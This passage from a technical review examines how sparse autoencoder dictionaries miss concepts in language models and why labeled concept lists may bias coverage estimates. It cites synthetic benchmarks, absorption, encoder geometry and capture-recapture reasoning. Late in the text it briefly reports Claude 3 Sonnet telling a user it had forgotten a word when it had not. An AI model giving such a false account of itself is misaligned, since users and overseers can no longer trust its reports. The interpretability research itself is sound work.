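In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divided 384 planted concepts into a strong half and a weak half. The weak concepts occurred less often in one version and appeared at lower strength in another. Recovery of the weak half was worse in both versions.

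Chen and colleagues also designed a training method, Group Bias Adaptation, to help SAEs learn concepts that occur at different frequencies. It divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target firing frequency, and adjusts each latent's threshold until it fires about that often. According to them, a latent is most likely to learn a concept of frequency f if its target lies between f and roughly √f. For a concept present in one sample in 10,000, that means a target between one in 10,000 and one in 100. With a single target for all latents, recovery of the weak half fell sharply once those concepts occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the strong ones. With groups, the SAE still recovered a good share of them when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. Grouping had no clear advantage when the weak concepts differed in strength rather than frequency.

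Lamsiyah and colleagues highlight another experiment with this method, using 128 planted concepts. The SAE recovered all of them at a cosine similarity of 0.9 when the groups' targets covered the right frequencies, but only five (3.9%) when they did not. TopK was also sensitive to its settings, with recovery falling from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50.

All 128 concepts were equally frequent, so the drop to 3.9% was not a failure on rare concepts. It occurred because the targets in the poor run left out the concepts' frequency. The result shows that a setting can make a dictionary miss nearly everything in one frequency band. Suppose an SAE's targets suit concepts present in one input in 10 to one in 1,000, and all the labeled concepts fall in that range. The dictionary could recover every labeled concept but hardly any concept present in one input in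 a million. Reweighting the labeled concepts could not reveal this failure, because none of them would be in the band where it occurred.

Hierarchy can reverse the frequency order. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give an example with three concepts, pet, dog and cat, where every dog or cat is also a pet. With one latent, the best direction is mostly pet with some dog and cat, and the latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the best solution is one for pet plus dog and another for pet plus cat. Neither latent fires on all pets, even though pet is the most frequent of the three concepts. With three latents, each concept can have its own.

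An evaluator's conclusion about the two-latent dictionary would depend on which concepts were labeled and on the criterion for recovery. If a concept counts as recovered when a latent fires on the right inputs, the dictionary recovers dog and cat but misses pet. An evaluator who had labeled only pet would report 0% coverage, when the true coverage is two out of three. If dogs and cats are equally common, each latent detects pet with perfect precision but a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67. If the evaluator instead compares directions, and the concepts are perpendicular, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each concept it combines, so the dictionary recovers none of the three at a threshold of 0.8.

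People often label general concepts, so this kind of splitting could make labeled concepts harder for a dictionary to find than unlabeled ones. It also makes a single missed concept weaker evidence that others are missing. In the simple allocation model, a dictionary that missed a common concept also missed every rarer one, but here it misses "pet" because it has found "dog" and "cat".

Interference can also cause errors, even when all concepts are equally common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights. It assumes that concepts are independent and equally frequent, so its theory doesn't cover the effects of rarity. It shows that an SAE can have the lowest possible loss and still fail to recover the concepts' activations.

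One of their examples has three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a sample contains all three, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder measures each concept along its own direction, but half of each of the other two strengths counts against it. For the strongest concept, this gives

0.7 − 0.5/2 − 0.3/2 = 0.3.

The same calculation gives zero for the middle concept and a negative number for the weakest, which ReLU sets to zero. The latents for two of the three concepts therefore do not fire, even though the dictionary contains all three directions exactly. An evaluator would find these mistakes by checking when the latents fire, but would report perfect recovery after comparing directions alone.

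The problem is smaller when concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, each occurs alone in about 98% of the inputs that contain it, and the encoder reads it correctly in those inputs. That share falls to 25% if each is present in half of all inputs. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes complete as concepts become extremely sparse, if the dictionary is large enough and overlapping directions point away from each other. They also propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many concepts share, as a partial remedy when concepts are less sparse.

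A concept with its own dimension has no interference from other concepts. Cui and colleagues mention theoretical work by Scherlis and others suggesting that networks tend to make less important concepts share dimensions. If people mostly label concepts that are important to the model, the labeled concepts would have less interference than the rest, and the list would overstate the dictionary's coverage even if every concept were equally frequent.

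### A larger benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Most synthetic experiments isolate one or two of these effects. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines several of them at a larger scale. Its standard dataset has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active in each sample. Two-thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees. A concept in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active together. The dataset also has weaker random correlations among concepts.

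They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts. If each latent can count for only one concept, even a perfect dictionary of that size recovers at most a quarter of the concepts.

The main scores do not include this shortfall. To calculate F1, the researchers match each latent to the concept with the most similar direction, test how well it detects that concept, and average over the latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best score, about 0.88, but the average leaves out any concept that no latent matches. If every latent matched a different concept and the unmatched concepts counted as zero, the average over all 16,384 concepts would be only about 0.22. AxBench's list had the same kind of selection.

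A list of common concepts would be less misleading in this benchmark than in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, because the frequencies are less uneven. They start from a curve in which frequency falls as one over the square root of rank, which gives the most frequent quarter of the concepts about half of all occurrences. If a dictionary recovered exactly that quarter, an evaluator who listed concepts in proportion to their frequency would expect a score of about 50%, twice the true coverage. The equivalent score for the weaker SAEs in the earlier experiment was about seven times the true coverage.

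Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dense probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts, which had a mean F1 of 0.974. The gap between this and the latents' 0.88 is approximate, because the latents' matches may not be the same 4,096 concepts. Every concept here exists as a direction, yet the best latents still do worse than dense probes. The same could be true of harmful intent, so the gap there is not by itself evidence that the model lacks a single concept of it.

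Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the dataset to see what affects the scores:

| Change to the dataset | Effect on the dictionaries |
|---|---|
| More interference, by using fewer dimensions | Most designs reconstruct the activations less well |
| Stronger correlations between concepts | Reconstruction mostly improves, and F1 falls slightly |
| More varied patterns of correlation | Almost no effect |
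| Lower frequencies for all concepts | Broadly the same ranking of designs |
| More variable strength within each concept | Latents' directions match better, but F1 falls for every design |
| Deeper family trees | Broadly the same ranking of designs |

Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit whatever part of the activation remains unexplained, was the one design that did not follow the pattern for interference. As interference increased, its reconstructions improved but its match to the planted concepts got worse, so anyone who judged dictionaries by reconstruction would have drawn the wrong conclusion about coverage.

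The test of lower frequencies multiplied every concept's frequency by the same factor, so the ratios between common and rare concepts did not change. It therefore did not test a steeper fall in frequency with rank, the change that would most affect a biased list.

The ranking of designs was fairly similar for planted and labeled concepts. Matryoshka SAEs usually matched the planted concepts best, despite their weaker reconstruction, and were also best at detecting labeled concepts in SAEBench. This is some evidence that labeled concepts can show which of two designs is better, even if the absolute scores are misleading. The evidence is limited because both tests concern the concepts that latents detect well, and neither measures how many concepts have no latent.

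### Assumptions built into the data

In nearly all of these experiments, each concept is a single direction with its own strength, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. A failure here can't be due to concepts that aren't directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failures to how SAEs are designed and trained. Failures in language models may have other causes, because a real model may represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. A dictionary that did well on planted directions could still miss those concepts.

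The researchers also have to choose how many concepts there are, how unevenly they occur and how much they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. The choices matter, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts under one assumption about frequencies and 43% under another.

Planted concepts also have no names, so the data show which ones a dictionary recovers but not which ones people would have labeled. Any estimate of the bias therefore needs an assumption about labeling. The calculations above assumed that people label concepts in proportion to their frequency. If a dictionary recovers the most frequent 8% of the concepts in the realistic version of the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the expected score under that labeling assumption is about 55%. If people instead label in proportion to the square root of frequency,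 the expected score falls to about 33%, because a concept that is 100 times as common is only ten times as likely to be labeled.

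## Which concepts dictionaries miss in trained models

Researchers don't have a full list of a trained model's concepts, so they can't calculate the bias of a labeled list as they can with planted concepts. They can measure whether recovery of the concepts they can name depends on some property, then consider whether and how unlabeled concepts are likely to differ in that property. The best-studied properties are how often a concept occurs, how general it is, and what shape it takes in activation space.

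### Frequency and the size of the dictionary

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short text naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists that mentioned Feynman only as an example would fail, but one that covered such physicists and "especially" Feynman would barely pass.

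Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Some of the missing boroughs may have latents with misleading descriptions, as many concepts did in AxBench. The dictionary may also represent a borough with several latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The 60% is therefore the share of boroughs that have a single latent whose description matches them, and counting groups of latents could give a higher figure.

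To see what decides whether a concept gets its own latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while those with few or no mentions did not. The pattern was much the same in all four categories. The chance of finding a latent rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

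| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired in the sample | Live latents | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The simplest version of the allocation theory gives the same pattern if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law but call it speculative. They think their dictionaries quite likely fall orders of magnitude short of covering everything the model represents.

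The count of live latents is unreliable for rare concepts. A working latent that fires at random on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, in which case the researchers would have classed it as dead. They would almost certainly have done the same with a latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens. Some of the 65% classed as dead may therefore be useful latents that didn't fire because the sample was too small.

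Labeled concepts are probably easier to recover than unlabeled ones because they tend to be more frequent. Labeling a concept requires examples, and finding 1,000 natural examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require searching about a trillion tokens. A language model can write the examples instead, as in AxBench, but only for a concept that somebody has already thought of.

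Rarity also seems to explain few of the failures on existing lists. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, the largest of Kantamneni and colleagues' dictionaries should have had latents for concepts about 60 times rarer than those the smallest could capture, but scores hardly changed with size. So most of the concepts on their list were probably common enough for the small dictionaries, and the failures probably had other causes. Dictionaries could miss rare unlabeled concepts for those same reasons and also because the concepts are rare.

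The evidence has two main limits. First, the researchers counted a concept's occurrences by searching for a word, so they chose concepts that a single, fairly unambiguous word expresses. They could not have counted sarcasm or biding one's time this way, though they found latents for both. Second, the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, so a missing latent for a rare concept could mean either that the SAE saw too few examples or that the model saw too few and never represented the concept clearly.

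### Dictionaries specialized for rare concepts

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's training text, which helps separate these explanations. They started with an existing SAE of 16,384 latents for a small model in Google's Gemma family. They used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, then trained one copy of the SAE further on the retrieved text. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection.

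They then found the ten tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output, and measured what share of the tokens in a set of physics papers appeared in at least one latent's top ten. The specialized SAE covered a much higher share of the rare tokens than the general SAE used for comparison, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This suggests that the model had represented these terms and the general SAE had missed them. However, the measure is loose because a latent can promote a physics term without detecting the corresponding concept.

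Muhamed and colleagues also gave more weight to large errors, such as those on rare inputs. Instead of the average loss, they minimized

(1/t) · log(mean of exp(t · loss)),

which approaches the average loss when t is close to zero and the largest loss when t is very large. Suppose that 999 inputs in 1,000 have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1. Fixing the bad input lowers the average by only 0.0009. With t = 20, fixing it lowers the new loss from 0.65 to 0.10. Larger values of t increased the share of covered tokens that were rare. In a test on a very small model, the cost was a slightly higher average error.

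Specialization can also help in practice. In one test, a classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off latents related to gender and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. That accuracy was 76% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialized for biographies. After they retrained the classifier, the two were nearly equal, at 89% and 89.5%.

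A specialized dictionary can find concepts that nobody listed, as long as somebody chose the right field. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good seed text. An auditor who suspects that a model knows something unusual about virology can use virology papers as the seed, but without such a suspicion, the auditor doesn't know what text to collect. The method makes a dictionary less likely to miss rare concepts in fields people think to examine, so the remaining unknown concepts may be even less like the labeled ones.

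### How absorption damages general concepts

A concept's rarity affects whether it has a latent at all. Absorption can stop the latent of a very common concept from firing on some of the inputs where it should.

If an SAE had one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", both would fire on the token "short", and the sparsity term would penalize both. If the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the direction of its "short" latent, that latent can reconstruct the token alone, and the general latent does not need to fire. Training favors this solution because it lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction equally good.

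Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated the effect with four planted concepts in perpendicular directions. One appeared in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the 5% concepts appear only in samples that contained the 25% concept. The general concept's latent still had the right direction but no longer fired when the specific concept was present. The specific concept's latent pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions.

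If every latent's direction has length 1, two latents that each fire at strength 1 add 2 to the sparsity term. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, so a single latent along that sum adds only about 1.41. Using the single latent therefore lowers the sparsity term on every sample that contains the specific concept.

The criterion determines which of the two concepts appears damaged. The general latent fires on four-fifths of the samples it should, for an F1 of 0.89, while the specific latent fires on exactly the right ones. If an evaluator compares directions instead, the general latent matches its concept perfectly, but the specific latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its concept and fails a threshold of 0.8. A general concept with many specific concepts beneath it can lose much more. If specific latents fired in place of the general one on 60% of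 the general concept's occurrences, its recall would fall to 0.40 and its F1 to 0.57.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. They trained a dense probe for each letter and paired it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries performed as well as the probes. In one dictionary, the best latent for words that start with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words, but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

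To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers switched off the "short" latent and measured how much less the model favored S over other letters. The effect was far larger than that of switching off any other latent. It disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe.

They counted a word as a case of absorption only if the dense probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter activated, and one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest. This probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out words where several latents share the effect or where the main latent activates weakly. Even so, absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

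Increased absorption may be another reason why larger dictionaries did no better on Kantamneni and colleagues' list. A larger dictionary has latents for more specific concepts, and those latents can absorb the general ones. On a list with many general concepts, this could cancel some of the benefit of the additional latents, even while coverage of specific unlabeled concepts improves.

Many labeled concepts are general categories, such as professions, languages and news topics. If unlabeled concepts are mostly more specific, absorption makes the labeled ones harder to recover than the unlabeled ones by any criterion based on firing. This bias is opposite to the one from frequency, but the evidence for it is weaker. First letters may be an extreme case, because each covers thousands of words and dictionaries have latents for many individual words. A latent for a profession may lose far less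 to absorption. Some of the unknown concepts that matter most could also be general. A model's tendency to mislead users might have many specific forms, each with a latent that could absorb part of it.

Absorption also causes different problems for labeled and unlabeled concepts. Evaluators can use labels to find cases where the concept is present but its latent doesn't fire. An investigator who has no labels and looks at the inputs where the latent fires most strongly may describe the concept correctly and never learn about these gaps. The gaps are most dangerous when an auditor takes the latent not firing as evidence that the concept is absent.

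### What Matryoshka dictionaries change

Matryoshka SAEs reduce the incentive for absorption. During training, each of several nested portions of the dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, for instance the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and the whole dictionary (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025). If the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 100 and the one for "short" comes later, the first 100 have to reconstruct "short" without its own latent. Their error therefore rises if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate.

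*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares standard and Matryoshka SAEs on planted concepts, some of which appear only with a more general one. The standard SAE's latent for the general concept did not activate when a specific concept was present, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs also had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs in SAEBench, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). That paper cautions that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents will appear when researchers repeat the training or change the sparsity.

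A milder kind of absorption can remain. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on activations from three models that process images. For most of these SAEs, they inferred a hierarchy by treating one latent as the parent of another if it usually fired whenever the other did. In an ordinary TopK dictionary, about a third of the latents belonged to such a hierarchy. But when a parent and child fired together, the parent tended to fire weakly if the child fired strongly, which they call soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary, hard absorption but were still prone to soft absorption.

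Soft absorption would not affect a test based only on whether a latent fires. It could lower a score such as AUC, which depends on how examples rank by the strength of the latent's firing, because a clear example of a specific concept would rank below a vaguer example of the general one. The study cannot show how common hard absorption is, because parents and children that rarely fire together don't enter the inferred hierarchy, so the worst cases are excluded.

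Grandien and colleagues tested two versions of Matryoshka SAEs, and the one with nested dictionaries learned mostly abstract concepts. Matryoshka SAEs also missed most of the planted concepts in the synthetic experiment with realistic frequencies. Their good scores on labeled concepts may therefore come partly from the general concepts on the list, which nesting protects. If so, the scores are weak evidence that Matryoshka SAEs also cover more of the specific concepts nobody has labeled.

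### The shape that each encoder assumes

A concept can be hard for a particular SAE to isolate even if it is common and has no more specific concepts beneath it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an encoder's design limits the regions of activation space in which a latent can fire. A latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept occupies such a region.

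A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction, at distances of about 2, 5 and 9 from the origin. A latent can separate the nearest or the farthest from the other two, but it can't isolate the middle one, because any latent that fires on the concept at 5 also fires on at least one of its neighbors.

A TopK latent fires only if its score is among the k highest, so the region of inputs where it fires depends on the other latents and can be more flexible. This works if concepts differ in angle. But a TopK SAE uses k latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have about the same number of dimensions.

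Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE to show that another design could reach other concepts. It gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space, and measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype. It converts these distances into activations that sum to 1, with the largest values for the nearest prototypes and exact zeros for distant ones. Each latent can therefore fire in a limited region around its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary.

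| Encoder | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | Where its score is among the k highest | Those that differ in angle and have similar numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near its prototype, relative to other prototypes | Those that are far apart |

The researchers tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for one concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on both. In another test, with five concepts of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. The other designs could adapt the number of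 active latents.

The pattern was similar in trained networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, and ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On Imagenette, the set of easy photographs, SpaDE's best latents again matched the classes most closely. These tests favor SpaDE somewhat, because every input belonged to exactly one class, whereas ordinary text usually contains many concepts at once. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim their design is the best in general.

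All the concepts in these experiments had labels, so the results don't directly compare labeled and unlabeled concepts. But the way evaluators choose concepts suggests how the two might differ. Evaluators usually want a dense probe to succeed on a concept first, and the most common dense probe, logistic regression, draws a flat boundary, as ReLU and JumpReLU encoders do. A concept that no flat boundary can separate may therefore be left out of the test, or may not count against the dictionary if it is included. If so, labeled concepts are more likely than others to have the shape these encoders assume.

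### Concepts that lie along curves

Some concepts, such as temperature, age and year, take a continuous range of values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines them in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For sentences that differed mainly in one such value, the activations lay along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

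An SAE could represent a curve with a few latents that always fire together and span the space around it, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. The paper reports that SAEs of five designs did something in between. They needed many more latents than the curve had dimensions to reconstruct it well, and the latents overlapped and partly duplicated one another. Among latents for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the final digit, firing on one year in every ten.

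Yes-or-no labels fit these pieces better than they fit the whole curve. An evaluator with a label for Wednesday may well find a latent for Wednesday and count it as a success. Without labels, the usual problem with split concepts remains, and comparing the latents' directions doesn't help much, because latents for different parts of a curve don't necessarily point in similar directions.

Firing patterns are more informative. A statistical model fitted to them estimates, for every pair of latents, whether the two fire together more or less often than the rest of the dictionary would predict. Latents for neighboring stretches of a concept may fire together, while those for distant stretches exclude each other, and both patterns count as links between latents. This method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without using labels. It also found a previously unidentified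 group for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

That is a clear example of a dictionary leading researchers to a concept nobody had listed. The paper still describes the method as unreliable, because many latents respond to several things and make the groups less distinct.

### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a concept that Claude 3.5 Haiku needs but few people would think to label. The model can predict when a line should end in text with a fixed line width. Because it sees only tokens, it has to track how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

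To test whether dictionaries were necessary, the researchers first tried to study this behavior without one, by training probes and swapping activations between inputs. They made little progress and later realized they had trained probes for the wrong quantities. They then used a dictionary of 10 million latents, from a close relative of the SAE, to trace which latents contributed to the prediction of a line break in one example. Two of them seemed to respond to position in the line, one firing between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65.

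To find other latents that track the character count, the researchers averaged each latent's activation at every count and picked out ten whose averages rose and fell smoothly. Each of the ten is active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap and widen at higher counts. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through six dimensions. The ten latents together reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks. Replacing the activation's position on the curve with the position for another count changed where the model expected the line to end, so the model uses this position to predict line endings.

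People can describe a character count once they know about it, but they have no common word for "roughly 35 to 55 characters into the line". This is about as close to a model-native concept as anyone has documented in detail, yet a labeled test would probably have recorded it as a failure. Suppose the label is "exactly 40 characters" and all counts are equally common. The latent that fires from 35 to 55 covers 21 counts, so its precision is about 5% and its F1 about 0.09. The dictionary would score very poorly, even though it had split the count into ranges that led the researchers to the model's own representation.

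A dense probe would also have given an incomplete picture. Once the researchers knew what to look for, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985). Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Researchers have also reported simpler surprises. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it could not. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they raised its activation, the model revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget. The researchers remark that they might not have predicted that this concept would be involved. In an image model, Grandien and colleagues found a latent for "pool" that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, a category that photo annotators would be unlikely to propose.

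These cases show that a dictionary can fail on human-labeled concepts and still succeed on the model's own concepts. They don't show how often dictionaries succeed, because researchers found every case through a dictionary.

Concepts that researchers find by other means are better evidence on this point, but there are few of them. One comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for representations of whether each square held a black or a white piece, but probes showed that the model represents whether the piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. In a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, SAEs found only 9 of 180 concepts for the state of the board, which Templeton and colleagues cite as an example of SAEs failing to learn expected concepts. That is a low score on concepts the model must track to play, though it comes from one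 small model and early SAEs.

### Which way labeled lists are biased

General concepts are usually also common, so a dictionary is likely to have a latent for each, but absorption is likely to leave gaps in where that latent fires. Whether frequency or absorption creates the larger bias depends partly on what counts as recovering a concept. If some latent only needs a description that names the concept, gaps hardly matter and frequency should have the larger effect. Labeled concepts are then probably easier to recover, and the share of them that a dictionary misses is a reasonable lower bound on the share it misses among unlabeled concepts. If the latent has to fire on nearly all the right inputs, absorption could make general labeled concepts harder to recover than specific unlabeled ones, and the lower bound may fail.

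| Property | Likely direction of bias | Strength of the evidence | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Labeled concepts are easier, because they are more common | Strong for nameable single-word concepts in one large model, with support from specialized dictionaries | How often unlabeled concepts occur, and whether the rule holds for abstract ones |
| Hierarchy | Labeled concepts are harder if they are more general and the criterion is based on firing | Strong that absorption exists, but weak that it makes labeled lists harder overall | Absorption rates for ordinary categories in language models, and how general unknown concepts are |
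| Geometry | Labeled concepts are probably easier, because tests favor those that simple probes can detect | Strong on artificial data, but limited to case studies in large language models | What share of a model's concepts are curved or otherwise unsuited to the encoder, and how many of those leave no useful latents |

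## Estimates of missing concepts that use no labeled list

Evaluators can also look for missing concepts without naming any. They can measure what a dictionary fails to reconstruct, train it again to see which latents change, or test its latents on new text. Each method has its own biases, which the labeled results can partly check.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Concepts without a latent should contribute to an SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, but so should other flaws. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two by fitting a linear map B that predicts the error from x itself. The error then has two parts:

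x − x̂ = Bx + (x − x̂ − Bx).

If a dictionary lacks a concept's direction, a linear map can recover that concept from x, with some interference, and predict the error caused by its absence. Missing concepts should therefore contribute mostly to the linear part of the error, Bx. The rest is the nonlinear error.

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about 60 active latents per token. The nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the activations' variance at every size. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the fitted curve suggests that some would remain even in an enormous dictionary. They attribute only the shrinking part to absent concepts. Their curves imply these shares of the activations' variance:

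| Part of the error | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent concepts | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Other linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% |

They trained new SAEs on each part to check that the two differ. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. The nonlinear error's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error may also contain some missing concepts.

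Between these sizes, the share of variance that Engels and colleagues attribute to absent concepts fell by almost three-quarters, while scores on Kantamneni and colleagues' list at the same layer hardly changed. The larger dictionaries were evidently learning something that the labeled list didn't test, perhaps new concepts or finer versions of concepts that the smaller dictionaries already had.

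The 3.3% can't be converted into a number of concepts, because a missing concept's contribution to the error depends on how often it occurs and how strong it is. Suppose each missing concept adds a tenth of the activations' average variance to the error on every token where it occurs. Then 330 missing concepts would account for the 3.3% if each occurs on one token in 1,000, but it would take 330 million if each occurs on one token in a billion. Explained variance is no better a guide, because *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows on synthetic data that latents mixing several concepts can reconstruct activations better than the correct latents.

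### Training again with a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random values from which an SAE's latents start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

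Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B shared only 30% of them, and two of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent matched to it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. The other dictionary apparently had no latent for this concept, which people can easily understand but few would put on a list.

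Overlap is much higher between other dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of equal size for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and found matches for 94% of latents. They used ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent than TopK SAEs. Overlap also falls as dictionaries grow.

The number of latents active at once can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sets of three TopK dictionaries on one layer of a small model. The share of latents with a match in both of the other dictionaries was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. At 256, most latents rarely or never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% had both matches.

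### New latents in larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%, so together they carried information that it lacked.

But a new latent doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. A small dictionary might have separate latents for blue and for square, while a larger one has a latent for blue squares. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE on the latents' directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each,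 so it would count as new at their threshold of 0.7 even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. The drop in squared error shows that the new latents were useful overall, but not that each one represented a missing concept.

Their labeled tests didn't show a steady gain from the additional latents either. They trained one-latent probes on eight datasets, using GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes, and the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

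### Two dictionaries as two catches

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in an area without seeing them all. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of marked animals in it should equal their share of the whole population, so

population = first catch × second catch / marked animals in the second catch.

Two dictionaries trained with different seeds resemble the two catches in a capture-recapture study, with shared latents as the marked animals caught again. If each has 10,000 latents and they share 3,000, the estimate is 10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000, or about 33,000 concepts. The two dictionaries together contain 17,000, which leaves about 16,000 that are in neither. Each dictionary would cover 30% of the concepts, which equals the share of its latents that also appear in the other.

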